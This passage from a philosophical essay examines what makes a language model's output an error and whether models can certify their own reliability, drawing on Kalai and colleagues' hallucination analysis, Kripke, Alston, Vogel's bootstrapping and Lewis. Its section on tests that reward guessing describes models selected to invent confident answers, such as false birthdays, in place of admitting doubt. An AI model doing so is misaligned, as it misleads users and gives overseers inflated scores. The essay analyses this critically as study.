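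Whether fine-tuning selects for truth therefore depends on how the feedback is produced. When a program rewards a model for sums that a calculator confirms, the reward doesn't depend on anyone's opinion, and Coelho Mollo and Millière's argument is convincing. The argument is much weaker when the reward is the approval of a rater who can't check the answer. Most chatbots have had both kinds of training, so the standard of correctness for their states about arithmetic may differ from the standard for their states about medical advice.

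Other critics doubt that training on text can create a link to the world at all. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’?*, holds that only living organisms have such a link, through their dealings with what matters to them, and that language coordinates with it but can't create it. Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content*, is more hopeful. The structure of a model's internal states might correspond to the structure of something in the world, as distances on a map correspond to distances between towns. Williams thinks the states could represent the world if the model exploits that correspondence in a way that explains its success at a task. But a model that deals only in text may never perform the right sort of task.

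Ruyant (2025), in *What do Large Language Models Represent?*, draws a quite different answer from the philosophy of scientific models. He treats a language model like a city map or the equations for a pendulum, and asks what it is a model *of*. He concludes that norms of appropriate use decide this, rather than similarity or users' intentions. An inaccurate map of Lisbon is still a map of Lisbon, and a tourist who steers by it in Brussels is misusing it, not turning it into a map of Brussels. On his account, the makers of a language model set most of these norms, first by choosing which texts to train on and then by fine-tuning. The model represents a class of "appropriate" pieces of writing, and a chatbot's reply is a sample of how an imaginary conversation might go.

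On this view, a false statement about lightning is not a defect in the model, because its makers didn't design it to be accurate about the world. A person who treats the reply as information about lightning is misusing the model.

Ruyant gives three reasons for thinking that language models are about language, some stronger than others. Some models split "undesired" into "und", "es" and "ired", and he points out that such fragments don't stand for anything in the world. But letters don't either, and people use them to write about the world. He also notes that developers train the models on text and call them models of language. That description seems to fit pretrained models better than chatbots that developers have fine-tuned for accuracy and sell as sources of information. Ruyant himself lists factual constraints among those that shape the class of appropriate writing. If a company's own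 standard of appropriateness requires replies to be true, a false reply fails that standard and is still an error.

If model outputs have no meaning, they can't be false. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (Hattiangadi and Schoubye, 2025) argues that they have none, because words have literal meanings only if certain intentions lie behind them, and language models can't plausibly have those intentions. Someone who follows Millikan would reply that a model's sentences get their meaning from the conventions of English. The disagreement matters little for judging reliability, because a reader who takes a model's answer about lightning at face value can end up with a false belief whoever is right. One can then assess the process that led from the reader's question to that belief, with the model as one component.

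### Why a good fit to text still yields false statements

The model copied the lightning mistake, but language models also produce false statements that nobody ever wrote. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked an open-source model for the birthday of Adam Kalai, the lead author, and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave "03-07" (3 July or 7 March), 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in the autumn.

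They prove that errors of this kind would arise even if the training text contained no mistakes at all. The proof relates the task of producing true statements to that of sorting statements into true and false. Divide all the plausible statements in some area into a set V of valid ones and a set E of errors. Make up a test in which half the statements come from real text, and are therefore valid, and half are random draws from E. Then use the language model as a marker, counting a statement as valid if the model gives it a probability greater than 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of errors. The result is

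error rate of the model's own statements ≥ 2 × (share of the test it mismarks) − |V|/|E| − δ

where |V| is the number of valid statements, and δ is the difference between the total probability that the model gives to the statements above the threshold and the probability that real text gives to the same statements.

The model can mismark a false statement by giving it a probability above the threshold. It then outputs that statement more often than the statement comes up among the test's random errors. The model can also mismark a true statement by giving it too little probability. Unless δ is large, the model gives statements below the threshold about as much total probability as real text does, so the probability missing from the true statement must have gone to others below the threshold. Few of them are true, and each has a probability of at most 1/|E|, so the true ones together can receive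 at most |V|/|E|. The rest goes to false statements, which the model will sometimes output.

Suppose the statements give the birthdays of 1,000 people whom writers mention equally often, and the training text includes only 800 of these birthdays. The model has learned those 800 exactly. It also correctly gives 20% of its probability to statements about the other 200 people, but no pattern links people to birthdays, so it can only spread that 20% evenly over their 73,000 possible dates. Each of these statements then has a probability of 1/365,000, just under the threshold of 1/364,000, so the model wrongly marks the 200 true ones as errors. They make up 20% of the valid half of the test, or 10% of the whole test. The formula therefore gives an error rate of at least 2 × 10% − 0.3%, or 19.7%. The model's actual error rate is slightly higher, at 19.9%, because 20% of its statements are about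 these 200 people and 364 out of 365 of those are false.

The example has a δ of zero, and Kalai and colleagues argue that pretraining usually makes δ small. If the model gave the statements above the threshold too much or too little total probability, scaling their probabilities down or up would improve its predictions, and training tends to find such improvements. They call a small δ a form of calibration. It is much weaker than matching every level of confidence to a success rate, because it compares only two totals.

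Kalai and colleagues also show how to estimate the error rate from the training text. Alan Turing found that the share of items that appear exactly once in a sample is a good estimate of the chance that the next item will be new. So if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The exact theorem subtracts a few terms from this figure. The largest is about 12 percentage points with a million training examples, which makes the guarantee fairly weak, but it falls to 1.5 with 100 million. The bound can't be raised much, because Kalai and colleagues describe a procedure that makes only about this share of errors.

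False statements are avoidable. A program that looks up answers to a fixed list of questions, does sums on a calculator and otherwise outputs "I don't know" will never make a false statement. Neither will a program that reproduces random documents from an error-free collection. But both programs fit the training text badly, because they give no probability to the many true things that people might write next.

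The invented birthday and the saying about lightning fail in different ways. The theorem assumes the source text has no errors, so no document in it would contain the invented birthday. The birthday is therefore an error whether one judges by the text or by the world. The saying fits the text and conflicts only with the world. Kalai and colleagues treat such copied misconceptions as a separate cause of errors and leave them out of the formal argument. The theorem starts with statements already divided into valid ones and errors, so it shows how many errors to expect but not what makes them errors.

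### When tests reward guessing

Fine-tuning reduces some of these mistakes, particularly common misconceptions, but Kalai and colleagues argue that invented details persist because of how developers test their models. Most tests give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so even a birthday guessed at random earns an average of 1/365 of a point, while admitting doubt earns nothing. Of the ten popular tests they examined, nine marked answers as right or wrong and gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth used a language model to grade replies on a scale, but under its instructions "I don't know" might still have scored below a fair reply with invented details.

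The proposed remedy is to put the marking scheme in the question. The instructions would ask for an answer only if the model is more than, say, 90% confident, and would state that a correct answer earns 1 point, a mistake loses 9 and "I don't know" earns 0. If the model has a probability p of being right, its expected score for answering is p − 9(1 − p), which is above zero only when p is above 0.9. For any other threshold t, the penalty for a mistake is t/(1 − t). Some school examinations already use this kind of marking. The proposal would at least stop penalising a model that abstains when it should, but someone still has to pick the threshold, and one that is sensible for trivia would be dangerously low for drug doses.

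Guessing poses a problem for the view that training sets the standard. If developers keep the versions of a model that score best on ordinary tests, they select for guessing, and a model that invents a birthday is doing what it was selected to do. That doesn't make the invented date correct. Only guesses with the right date earned points, so the selection still depended on true birthdays, much as the selection of sperm cells depended on the few that reached an egg. A defender of the view can hold that the habit of guessing is not a malfunction but that each wrong guess is an error.

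### Which rule did the model learn?

A history of correct answers is consistent with more than one rule. Saul Kripke's *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982) describes an imaginary person who has done many additions, but never with a number as large as 57. Asked for 68 + 57, he answers 125. A sceptic suggests that he should have answered 5, because he had always meant *quus* by "plus". The quus of two numbers is their sum if both are below 57, and 5 otherwise. All his earlier answers fit quus as well as they fit plus. The sceptic asks what fact about the person makes 125 the answer that accords with what he meant.

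Kripke argued that a person's disposition to answer 125 doesn't establish that they mean addition by "plus". People are also disposed to make mistakes, such as forgetting to carry a digit, and nobody thinks these mistakes are part of what they mean by "plus". So what a person would answer doesn't determine what they should answer. Likewise, a calculator that outputs 5 might be a broken adding machine or a working quus machine, and Kripke thought that only the designer's intentions could settle which it is.

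A trained system also has a finite history, and we can count the functions that fit it. Suppose a model learns addition from every pair of numbers from 0 to 56, and users then ask it about numbers up to 99. Training covered 3,249 of the 10,000 pairs in that range. Each of the other 6,751 pairs could have any of the 199 possible answers from 0 to 198, so the number of functions that fit the training data perfectly, including both addition and quus, has more than 15,000 digits.

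Developers can reply that learners don't choose among these functions at random. A learner with no preferences could never generalize beyond its examples, and in practice training favours some functions over others, often fairly simple ones. Addition has a shorter description than quus, so if a model gets every training sum right, it is reasonable to bet that it adds rather than quadds. Anyone who doubts this can check by giving the model 68 + 57.

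Simplicity is good evidence about what a trained model will do with 68 and 57. Unlike the person in Kripke's story, the model is a fixed set of numbers that determine its probabilities for every input, so there is a definite fact about what it will do. But if the model outputs 5, simplicity can't show that this is a mistake. The training history fits a model that learned to add and got this sum wrong just as well as a model that learned quus and got it right.

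The simplest function that fits the examples is a poor standard for judging a model's answers, even though it doesn't depend on what the model does. For the Covid detectors that relied on the space above a patient's shoulders, a rule about shoulders fits the training images and is surely simpler than a rule about diseased lungs. By that standard, a model that diagnosed Covid in a healthy person standing low in the frame would be right, which nobody who builds or uses such a model would accept. Simplicity also depends on the vocabulary used to write the rule. A language with a basic word for quus and none for plus would need extra clauses to define addition.

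Theories based on function have the same problem. If a harmless look-alike would have triggered the jay's state during learning, then the state correlated with "monarch or look-alike" all along, and its later response to a look-alike is not a mistake. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem, and Dretske and Millikan have each offered solutions that others dispute. Coelho Mollo and Millière allow that a model's internal states may divide up the world in ways that match no human concept, so calling such a state wrong about dogs would assume that it represents dogs.

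For most practical purposes, the user's question can settle whether an answer is an error, even though the training history can't. A teacher who types 68 + 57 is asking for a sum, so 5 is a wrong answer whatever rule produced it. The rule still matters a great deal for predicting the model's other answers, but not for marking this one. Kripke's sceptic would ask what makes it true that the teacher means plus. Kripke's own response appealed to the agreement of a community of speakers, and many philosophers find it unsatisfying. But the doubt applies equally to anyone who adds, so it gives no special reason to distrust trained systems.

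The reply does mean that the standard comes from the person asking, and so from outside the model. This is hardly noticeable in arithmetic, since everyone uses the plus sign the same way. It is more of a problem for words such as "helpful", which people use differently in exactly the cases where they want help.

### Errors that the system cannot detect

Mark Bickhard, a philosopher and psychologist, has objected since the 1990s that on theories like Dretske's and Millikan's, only an outside observer can detect an error. The observer must be able to compare the jay's state with the butterfly and know how the state got its function. The jay can't make that comparison. But animals do notice their errors, and they couldn't learn from them otherwise. So Bickhard requires a theory of representation to explain how a system can detect its own errors.

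His own theory ties representation to anticipation. A frog that flicks its tongue at a speck anticipates an outcome, such as the taste of food. If the speck is a pebble, that outcome doesn't occur, and the frog's own internal states register the difference. The implicit claim that flicking here would lead to food was false.

Bickhard also objects that history has no present effect. If an exact duplicate of a lion came into existence by chance, its heart would pump blood like any other, yet on Millikan's theory it would lack the function of pumping because it has no ancestors. Similarly, if training produced one language model and a freak accident produced an identical one, both would give the same false birthdays, but on this theory only the trained one would be in error. Defenders of historical functions mostly accept this consequence because such accidents never happen. The result is still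 odd, and a user given a false birthday would not care which copy it came from.

The obvious reply to Bickhard's main argument is that an answer can be false even if its producer cannot find out. Someone who copies a wrong date of birth from a gravestone and never sees the parish register is still wrong. A model that outputs an invented birthday is also wrong, even though nothing in its training or its own workings could expose the mistake. Bickhard seems to confuse what makes an answer wrong with how anyone discovers that it is wrong.

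This disposes of the claim that every error must be detectable, but Bickhard can settle for less. He needs only that a system which could never detect any error of its own doesn't really represent anything. That is harder to dismiss, and language models don't clearly fall on either side of it. While a model is in training, every prediction meets the word that actually came next, but the mismatch concerns text and not lightning. Afterwards, some of its errors do come within reach of its own checks. Kalai and colleagues asked one model ten times how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK, and it answered 2 or 3 each time. A related model that writes out its reasoning before answering spelled the word letter by letter and arrived at 1. No amount of spelling out will produce a birthday that was never in the training text. (A deployed system may also get corrections from search results, failed programs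 and annoyed users, whose own reliability is a further matter.)

Readers who only need to decide whether to rely on a system can leave the weaker claim to theorists of representation, but its practical counterpart is useful. When a system can check its own work, its mistakes tend to leave traces, whereas mistakes about isolated facts may leave none. One such trace is a conflict between the spelled-out word and the first answer.

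### Could assessors do without a standard?

On every proposal so far, it has been hard to explain where the standard comes from. One tempting response is to stop asking. W. V. O. Quine took a similar approach to human knowledge in *Epistemology Naturalized* (1969). Philosophers had long tried and failed to justify science by deriving it from sensory experience. Quine pointed out that we can study how people actually get from sensory stimulation to theories of the world, and asked, "Why not settle for psychology?"

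The counterpart for a language model would be a complete account of how training text and a prompt lead to an output. Such an account would be very useful to engineers. It would explain why the model adds "twice" to the sentence about lightning and predict what the model would add to many others. But to learn that the answer is false, the investigators would also have to consult someone who knew about lightning.

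Jaegwon Kim objected in *What Is "Naturalized Epistemology"?* (1988) that Quine had changed the subject. Epistemologists want to know which beliefs people are justified in holding. Evidence, as they use the word, gives someone a good reason to believe something. A causal link between sensory stimulation and a theory doesn't, because silly theories have causes too. One can make the same point about the word "reliable". An investigator can count how often a process yields truths without approving or disapproving of anything, but her choice to count truths rather than popular sayings reflects a view of what the process ought to get right.

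Kim added that psychologists can't even identify beliefs without evaluating them, because working out what people believe involves assuming that they are largely rational. Researchers who look for beliefs in language models have faced a similar problem. An investigator who applies Herrmann and Levinstein's accuracy condition needs a standard of correctness just to describe what the model believes.

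Quine later replied that he had never meant to get rid of norms. In 1986 he described the normative part of epistemology as a branch of engineering, "the technology of truth-seeking", which tells people how to reach a goal they already have. On this view, "don't trust astrologers" is like "don't build on sand". Psychology and statistics provide the facts, and the rule follows for anyone who wants true beliefs. Much of the testing of trained systems fits this description well. The rule against scoring a model on its training examples follows from probability theory for a developer who wants to know how the model will do on new cases.

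The reply answers Kim's complaint about norms for choosing methods, but it takes the goal for granted. Quine called that goal "prediction", a more cautious name than "truth", and he meant predicting what people will see, hear and feel. Anyone who relies on the saying about lightning will predict badly in that sense, and might shelter under a tree that lightning hit last week. A pretrained model predicts the next word, and the saying is an excellent guide to that. An engineer who follows Quine still has to decide whether her system is supposed to predict what people will experience or the next word, and she can't settle this by studying the system's psychology.

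## Can a system use its own methods to show that they are reliable?

A teacher without an answer key could have a marking model check its own marks, and she might feel reassured if it confirmed nearly all of them. Philosophers have doubted this kind of evidence for centuries, mostly in connection with human faculties. In the eighteenth century, Thomas Reid compared using reason to show that reason is reliable to asking a man whether he is honest, since he will say yes either way.

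Alston's *Epistemic Circularity* (1986) gives the standard modern account. In his example, a friend believes there is a goldfinch outside the kitchen window, and Alston wants to know whether the friend is right. If he looks for himself, he is relying on sense perception to check sense perception. A photograph doesn't help, because someone has to look at it. Even an ecology advanced enough to predict where each goldfinch would be, as astronomers located Neptune before anyone had seen it, would depend on what its builders had observed.

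Indirect arguments have the same problem. Perception lets people predict and control events, and different observers usually agree about what is in front of them, which would be surprising if perception were mostly wrong. But people have to look to find out that a prediction came true, and they have to listen to others to find out that they agree.

Alston uses the term *epistemic circularity* for relying on a source of belief to argue that the same source is reliable. For example, someone might survey perceptual beliefs, find that 97% of them are true, and conclude that perception is reliable. The conclusion isn't one of the premises, as it would be in an ordinary circular argument, but anyone who had to defend the premises for long enough would end up appealing to the reliability of perception. Alston calls a source *basic* if every otherwise good argument for its reliability draws premises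 from that source. He finds it plausible that perception, memory, introspection and reasoning are all basic, though he doesn't claim to have proved it.

### One hundred questions

When a trained system checks its answers by the method that produced them, the check can provide very little evidence that the method is reliable. Suppose a model answers 100 yes-or-no questions, such as whether 1,554 ÷ 37 is 42, and then checks each answer by the same method. It runs the same computation on the same question, so it gets the same answer, and its log records 100 successes whether it was right about 90 of the questions, 50 or none.

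A developer who mistook this log for a held-out test could apply Hoeffding's bound. With 100 questions, all marked correct, the margin is 13.6 points, so she would conclude with 95% confidence that the model's accuracy is at least 86.4%. She would reach the same conclusion about a model that is always wrong, because the model supplied the answers used to grade it.

The log also does not change the odds that the model is accurate. Suppose a teacher thinks the model is equally likely to be 90% or 60% accurate. It would certainly produce 100 confirmations in either case, so she should still think both are equally likely. If she instead picks one question at random, works it out herself and finds that the model was right, the odds become 90 to 60, and there is now a 60% chance that the model is 90% accurate.

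### Roxanne's petrol gauge

Jonathan Vogel turned this pattern into an objection to reliabilism in 2000. In his example, Roxanne's car has a petrol gauge that works perfectly, and she believes whatever it reads without knowing whether it is reliable. When it reads "full", she believes both that it reads "full" and that the tank is full, and she deduces that the gauge is right on this occasion. She repeats this on many days without ever checking the tank another way, then infers that the gauge is reliable.

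The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilism* explains why a reliabilist seems bound to accept Roxanne's reasoning. Her eyesight is reliable, so she is justified in believing that the gauge reads "full". The gauge is reliable too, so she is justified in believing that the tank is full. Deduction and induction are also reliable, so she is justified in concluding that the gauge is reliable. Vogel called this procedure *bootstrapping*, thought it plainly illegitimate, and concluded that a theory that permits it must be false.

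Changing the details doesn't remove the problem. Titelbaum shows in *Tell Me You Love Me* that it doesn't depend on induction. If Roxanne knew in advance that her gauge was either always right or always wrong, she could deduce that it was reliable after a single reading. Adding a condition about contrary evidence, as Goldman did, doesn't help either. *Reliabilism, Bootstrapping, and Epistemic Circularity* includes such a condition, but Vogel's case is still a problem because Roxanne has no evidence against her gauge.

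A reliabilist might reply that bootstrapping as a whole is unreliable. If 100 drivers follow Roxanne's procedure and 50 of them have broken gauges, all 100 will conclude that their gauges are reliable, and 50 will be wrong. The final belief then comes from a process with a 50% success rate, so it isn't justified. Vogel considered this reply and rejected it. The reply depends on treating the whole procedure as one process rather than as a chain of good ones, so whether the theory permits bootstrapping depends on how the generality problem is resolved.

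Stewart Cohen argued in 2002 that reliabilism shares this problem with any theory that lets a source provide knowledge before the person knows that the source is reliable. An evidentialist, for example, may hold that a reading of "full" is good evidence of a full tank even for someone who knows nothing about gauges. Roxanne can then collect her matches as before. Cohen called the result "easy knowledge".

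### What is wrong with bootstrapping?

Titelbaum objects to using a method to show its own reliability because such an investigation can't turn out badly. He calls an investigation of a claim *no-lose* if, beforehand, the investigator has no justification for the claim but knows that the investigation won't justify her in believing the claim is false, and that it will justify her in believing the claim if it is true.

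Titelbaum gives the example of a king who has heard a rumour that a visiting jester is a ladies' man. The king orders the jester to tell stories of his conquests, true ones if the rumour is true and convincing inventions if it is false. The jester does so, and the stories happen to be true. Titelbaum thinks it absurd that the king could now be justified in believing the rumour, since he ordered the stories himself. But any theory on which he is justified in believing the stories must also justify him in believing the rumour, if it lets him draw the obvious conclusion from them.

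The 100-question check fits the definition. A developer who knows how the check works knows before it starts that the log will contain no failures. If she also accepts a theory that a reliable model's log justifies trust in the model, she can expect to gain something if the model is good and lose nothing if it is bad.

Vogel had anticipated an objection of this kind. The process by which people know that they are conscious can't produce the result that they aren't, and nobody thinks it defective. Titelbaum answers that whenever a person can investigate the question, they have justification for the answer, so the first condition fails. This seems right, but his diagnosis is less satisfactory for a developer who doesn't realise that the check repeats the original computation. She doesn't know that the log can't contain failures, so the investigation isn't no-lose for her, yet the log is equally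 poor evidence of reliability.

In *Bootstrapping in General* (2010), Jonathan Weisberg rules out a kind of feedback in reasoning, regardless of what Roxanne knows about the check. Someone may infer intermediate conclusions from her starting evidence, but those conclusions can't then give a further claim more support than the starting evidence gave it. Roxanne starts with a list of gauge readings (full, three-quarters, a half), which doesn't by itself make it probable that the gauge is accurate. She reaches that conclusion only by inferring the contents of the tank from the readings and then using those contents to support the gauge. In the same way, a list of the model's answers (yes, no, no, yes) doesn't show that the model is accurate, and treating those answers as correct and then counting matches adds no support.

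*Proper bootstrapping* (2013) argues that Weisberg's blanket ban is too strong and that modest restrictions, drawn from an older discussion in the philosophy of science, are enough to block the case against reliabilism. Clark Glymour, a philosopher of science, had argued in *Theory and Evidence* (1980) that scientists may use part of a theory to calculate the quantities that test it, as long as some possible data would have counted against the theory. The 100-question check fails this requirement. Suppose instead that a model divides 1,554 by 37, gets 42, and then multiplies 42 by 37. This check meets the requirement, because the product might have come out as 1,564. Multiplying back is also a form of self-checking, so a good account of what goes wrong in bootstrapping should distinguish it from running the same division twice.

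Michael Bergmann, in *Epistemic Circularity: Malignant and Benign* (2004), looks instead at the state of mind of the person using the argument. If she already doubts her colour vision, that doubt undermines every belief she forms by looking at colours, so she can't use those beliefs to remove the doubt. The circle is harmful for her, though it may be harmless for someone who has no such doubt. This view gives the right answer for a teacher who has learned that the model gets only 60% of long divisions right, because the model's own confirmations should do nothing to restore her trust.

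Bergmann's account gives the wrong answer for a teacher who has never thought about the matter. It would count her circular argument as harmless, although her log is the same as a doubting teacher's. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity* makes this objection with Roxanne, who doesn't doubt her gauge but doesn't know whether it is reliable. Bergmann has identified one way a circular argument fails, but something else must explain why the log provides no evidence of reliability for anyone.

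Fleisher (2017), in *Method Coherence and Epistemic Circularity*, adds to reliabilism the condition that a method justifies beliefs only if the believer's other methods have appropriately tested it. Roxanne would need to use her dipstick, and the teacher would need to use a calculator or do the arithmetic herself. A sensible engineer would demand something similar. The condition is harder to apply to all of a person's methods at once, since the methods that do the testing also need to be tested.

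### Is some circularity unavoidable?

Requiring an independent check every time leads to an ancient difficulty called the *problem of the criterion*. Suppose we can't know anything from a source until we know that it is reliable, and can't know that until we know that some of its outputs are true. To learn that they are true, we need another source, which must be checked in the same way. Our sources are limited, so we eventually return to one we have already used, which means nobody could know anything under this requirement.

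Alston defends the circular argument by distinguishing being justified in a belief from having shown that it is justified. Suppose that a person who seems to see a tree, and has no reason to think otherwise, is justified in believing that there is a tree, without first having to be justified in believing that perception is reliable. She can then be justified in every premise of a track-record argument before she has considered its conclusion, and the argument can justify that conclusion. She relies on perception in practice throughout, but Alston thinks that relying on something doesn't require having justified it.

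Alston concedes that the argument can't persuade someone who really rejects perception, because that person won't accept the premises. It can still help someone who trusts her eyes in practice and wonders whether she has good reason to. A more serious problem arises if she tries to show that each premise is justified, and then that everything she used to show this is justified too. She will need the principle that perceptual beliefs are justified, and on Alston's view of justification she can defend that principle only by claiming that perception is reliable. That makes her argument circular in the ordinary logical sense. He concludes that complete reflective assurance is impossible for a basic source.

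Ernest Sosa accepts this circular reasoning for a different reason. He distinguishes *animal knowledge*, which is true belief from a reliable source, from *reflective knowledge*, which also requires a coherent view of one's own faculties and why they can be trusted. On his account, a person who uses perception to learn that perception is reliable gains such a view, so the circular reasoning is useful. Cohen and James Van Cleve object that Roxanne could use the same reasoning with her list of readings to acquire a coherent view of her gauge, and would then count as having reflective knowledge that it works.

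Van Cleve thinks we must either let a method help show its own reliability or give up knowledge altogether. He may be right about perception as a whole, but his argument doesn't extend to petrol gauges and language models, because people can test those by other means. In *The Reliability of Sense Perception* (1993), Alston defended our trust in established practices partly on the ground that we could abandon them only with extreme difficulty, if at all. That reason doesn't apply to a marking model, which a school could stop using within a week.

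### The method that predicts the reverse

If a method can be used to show its own reliability, so can bad methods. Induction is the practice of expecting observed patterns to continue. In the 1950s Max Black argued that its past success supports its future success, and that this argument isn't viciously circular even though it uses induction. In 1957 Wesley Salmon replied that a counter-inductive method, which expects past patterns to reverse, can be defended in the same way.

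A counter-inductive forecaster has seen the sun rise every day and predicts that it won't rise tomorrow. He has made this forecast on 100 days and has been wrong every time. If someone shows him the record, he will use the same reasoning to conclude that his method should work next time, because it has failed 100 times in a row.

Unlike the always-wrong model, the forecaster can see his mistakes. He observes the sunrise like everyone else and could accurately report a score of 0 out of 100. But under his method, past failures are a reason to expect success. Counting them won't change his mind, because inferring "it will fail again" from "it has always failed" is induction, which he rejects.

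A reliabilist can answer that the two defences are alike only in form. Induction is in fact reliable, so the argument from its record justifies trust in it. Counter-induction isn't, so the parallel argument justifies nothing, however satisfied the forecaster is. This is a fair reply to someone who claims that both methods are equally justified, but it doesn't help anyone choose between two methods without already knowing which is reliable. Alston made this point in his later book. A crystal-ball gazer can also claim that if crystal balls are reliable, a track record can show it. Alston wrote that telling someone who wants to sort good sources from bad ones that a reliable source could be used to show its own reliability is "to offer a stone instead of bread".

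If a school is choosing between two marking models and each endorses its own marks, the endorsements would not help the school decide which to buy, even if philosophers agreed that the better model's endorsement justifies its trust in itself. For testing trained systems, this problem matters more than whether justification can be circular.

### Systems shaped for something other than truth

Another kind of argument is based on how a source came to exist rather than on its track record. Alston mentions a hopeful version, on which humans wouldn't have survived unless their faculties gave them mostly true beliefs. Alvin Plantinga developed a pessimistic one, beginning with *Warrant and Proper Function* (1993). Natural selection favours behaviour that helps an animal survive and reproduce, so the animal's beliefs matter to selection only through their effect on its behaviour.

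Plantinga imagines a prehistoric man called Paul who wants to be eaten by a tiger. Whenever he sees one, he runs away to look for a better prospect, because he thinks that one is unlikely to eat him. His belief is false, but combined with his desire it keeps him alive. Since many such combinations would produce behaviour that helps a creature survive, Plantinga argued that if unguided evolution produced our faculties, the probability that they are reliable is low, or at best impossible to estimate. In *Where the Conflict Really Lies* (2011), he calculated that if a creature has 1,000 independent beliefs, each as likely to be false as true, the chance that at least three-quarters of them are true is less than 1 in 10⁵⁸.

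Plantinga argued against combining evolution with *naturalism*, the view that there is no God or anything like God. A person who accepts both and follows the argument has a reason to doubt all her beliefs, including naturalism and evolution. He therefore concluded that the combination defeats itself.

The usual reply is that true beliefs often help with survival. Paul's odd psychology saves him from one tiger, but he also has to avoid cliffs and snakes and find food and water, and each time a false belief would have to combine with a strange desire to produce the right action. A brain that keeps track of where things are can handle new situations without such luck. The calculation also treats beliefs as independent, although beliefs that come from the same pair of eyes tend to be right or wrong together. The reply is strong for beliefs about food and predators but much weaker for beliefs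 about quarks or the origin of the universe, which made no difference to our ancestors' survival.

Branden Fitelson and Elliott Sober pointed out in 1998 that even if evolution and naturalism alone made reliable faculties improbable, people might have other evidence that their faculties are reliable. Plantinga can answer that they would have to use those same faculties to gather the evidence, which is the kind of circularity Bergmann calls harmful. The hopeful version of the argument is also circular, because biologists used the same faculties to learn about evolution from fossils and living animals.

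Trained systems fit the argument's premise better than animals do, because developers know what they rewarded, and some of those rewards, such as raters' approval, can favour a popular mistake over the truth. A person who makes the argument about a model also avoids the self-defeat in Plantinga's case, because she reasons with faculties that the model's training didn't produce. A model that made the argument about itself would be in the same position as Plantinga's naturalist.

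In *Debunking Evolutionary Debunking* (2014), Katia Vavova examines how much doubt follows from the claim that evolution gave people their moral beliefs whether or not those beliefs were true. She argues that if the objection is that we have no independent reason to think our moral judgement reliable, it would discredit perception too, because we have no independent reason to think that reliable either. If the objection is that we have good reason to think our moral judgement mistaken, the critic has to show that evolution's influence leads away from the moral truth. That requires some idea of what the moral truth is, which the critic no longer has after setting aside every moral belief as suspect. In *Irrelevant Influences* (2018), Vavova argues that people should lower their confidence to the extent that they have good independent reason to think they are mistaken.

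The same distinction applies to doubts about a model. Suppose raters rewarded a model for its medical advice, and a doctor knows that many of them believe antibiotics cure colds. She has a specific, independent reason to distrust the model's answers about colds. Someone who knows only that the raters weren't doctors has a weaker reason for distrust. He can reasonably stop treating the raters' approval as a sign of truth, but he can't tell which answers are wrong, or how many, without medical knowledge from elsewhere. Vavova's problem is worst for the model itself, because if it set aside everything its training taught it about medicine, it would have no medical knowledge left for finding the raters' mistakes.

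### What a self-check can detect

The 100-question log was worthless because the second round could only copy the first. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so a second run can give different answers. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of being right each time it answers, and its errors on the two runs are independent. Both runs will be right on about 81% of the questions and both wrong on about 1%, so they will agree on about 82 of 100 questions and conflict on about 18. Each question has only two possible answers, so exactly one answer in each conflict is wrong. With 18 conflicts, the teacher knows without an answer key that at least 18 of the 200 answers are wrong.

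She doesn't know which ones. A model that is right only 10% of the time would also agree with itself on 82% of the questions, so she can't tell from the conflicts whether the model is usually right or usually wrong.

Alvin Goldman argues that if vision were randomly unreliable, people would see many contradictory things and stop trusting their eyes. The circular argument for trusting vision would then fail when it should. But according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, if vision is unreliable, it may be more likely to be systematically wrong than randomly wrong, and people would then go on trusting it. Similarly, rerunning a model won't expose an error it makes every time.

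Even so, a clean record on a check that could have failed is some evidence. If the model made independent random errors on 10% of questions, the chance of 100 agreements out of 100 would be about 2 in a billion. A teacher who sees 100 agreements can therefore rule out independent random errors at that rate. She can conclude that the model is stable on these questions and that any mistakes it makes on them are the same each time.

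A check finds more errors if it uses a different method from the original. Spelling out a word can expose a miscount of its letters, and multiplying back can expose a slip in division. Developers sometimes train a model on signals of this kind, including its own confidence. But the original method and the check may start from the same mistake. If a model takes "he shared 40 pencils with his friends" to mean that he kept 40, it can add the numbers in any order and work backwards from the answer, and every result will be consistent. A teacher will find that mistake only by comparing the model's reading with a different one, such as a colleague's or her own understanding of "shared". There are also theorems that limit what a learner can prove about its own accuracy.

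## What can a learner prove about its own accuracy?

A learner that gives probabilities can calculate its expected accuracy without an answer key. If a model grading 100 solutions gives each a 90% probability of being correct, its probabilities imply that about 90 are correct. The calculation is valid, but it relies on the 90% figure, which may be wrong. Several theorems establish how much a learner can prove about its accuracy from its own probabilities.

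### Methods that rate themselves highest

An inductive method, as the philosopher David Lewis used the term, is a systematic way of letting evidence determine degrees of belief. Someone choosing a method wants an accurate one, but she needs an inductive method to estimate how accurate each candidate is. In *Immodest Inductive Methods* (1971), Lewis compared this to choosing a consumer magazine by consulting the magazines' own rankings of consumer magazines. He called a method *immodest* if, by its own estimates, it is at least as accurate as every rival.

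A method is immodest if its own estimates rate no rival as more accurate. Immodesty is a poor reason to trust a method, since even crystal-gazing is immodest if the gazer looks into her ball to learn whether it works and sees "Yes". But a lack of immodesty is a good reason for distrust, because if method A's estimates favour method B, anyone who trusts A and wants accuracy should switch to B. Lewis therefore thought immodesty was necessary but not sufficient for stable trust in a method.

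Lewis tested the condition on Rudolf Carnap's family of methods. Each one predicts how common a kind of thing is by adding λ imaginary observations, split equally among the kinds, to the real ones. Suppose a bag holds red and white balls and someone has drawn a single red one. With λ = 2, the method adds one imaginary ball of each color and gives the next ball a probability of 2/3 of being red. With λ = 0, that probability is 1. Using Carnap's measure of accuracy, he proved that exactly one method in the family is immodest on any given sample. Unfortunately, when the sample is empty or contains only one kind, that method is λ = 0, which assigns a probability of 1 after a single draw.

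Lewis blamed the measure of accuracy. Stephen Spielman proposed excluding from the estimate any situation that the evidence has already ruled out. Lewis (1974) reported in *Spielman and Lewis on Inductive Immodesty* that, with this change, every method in the family is immodest on any evidence. The immodesty condition then gives no help in choosing among them.

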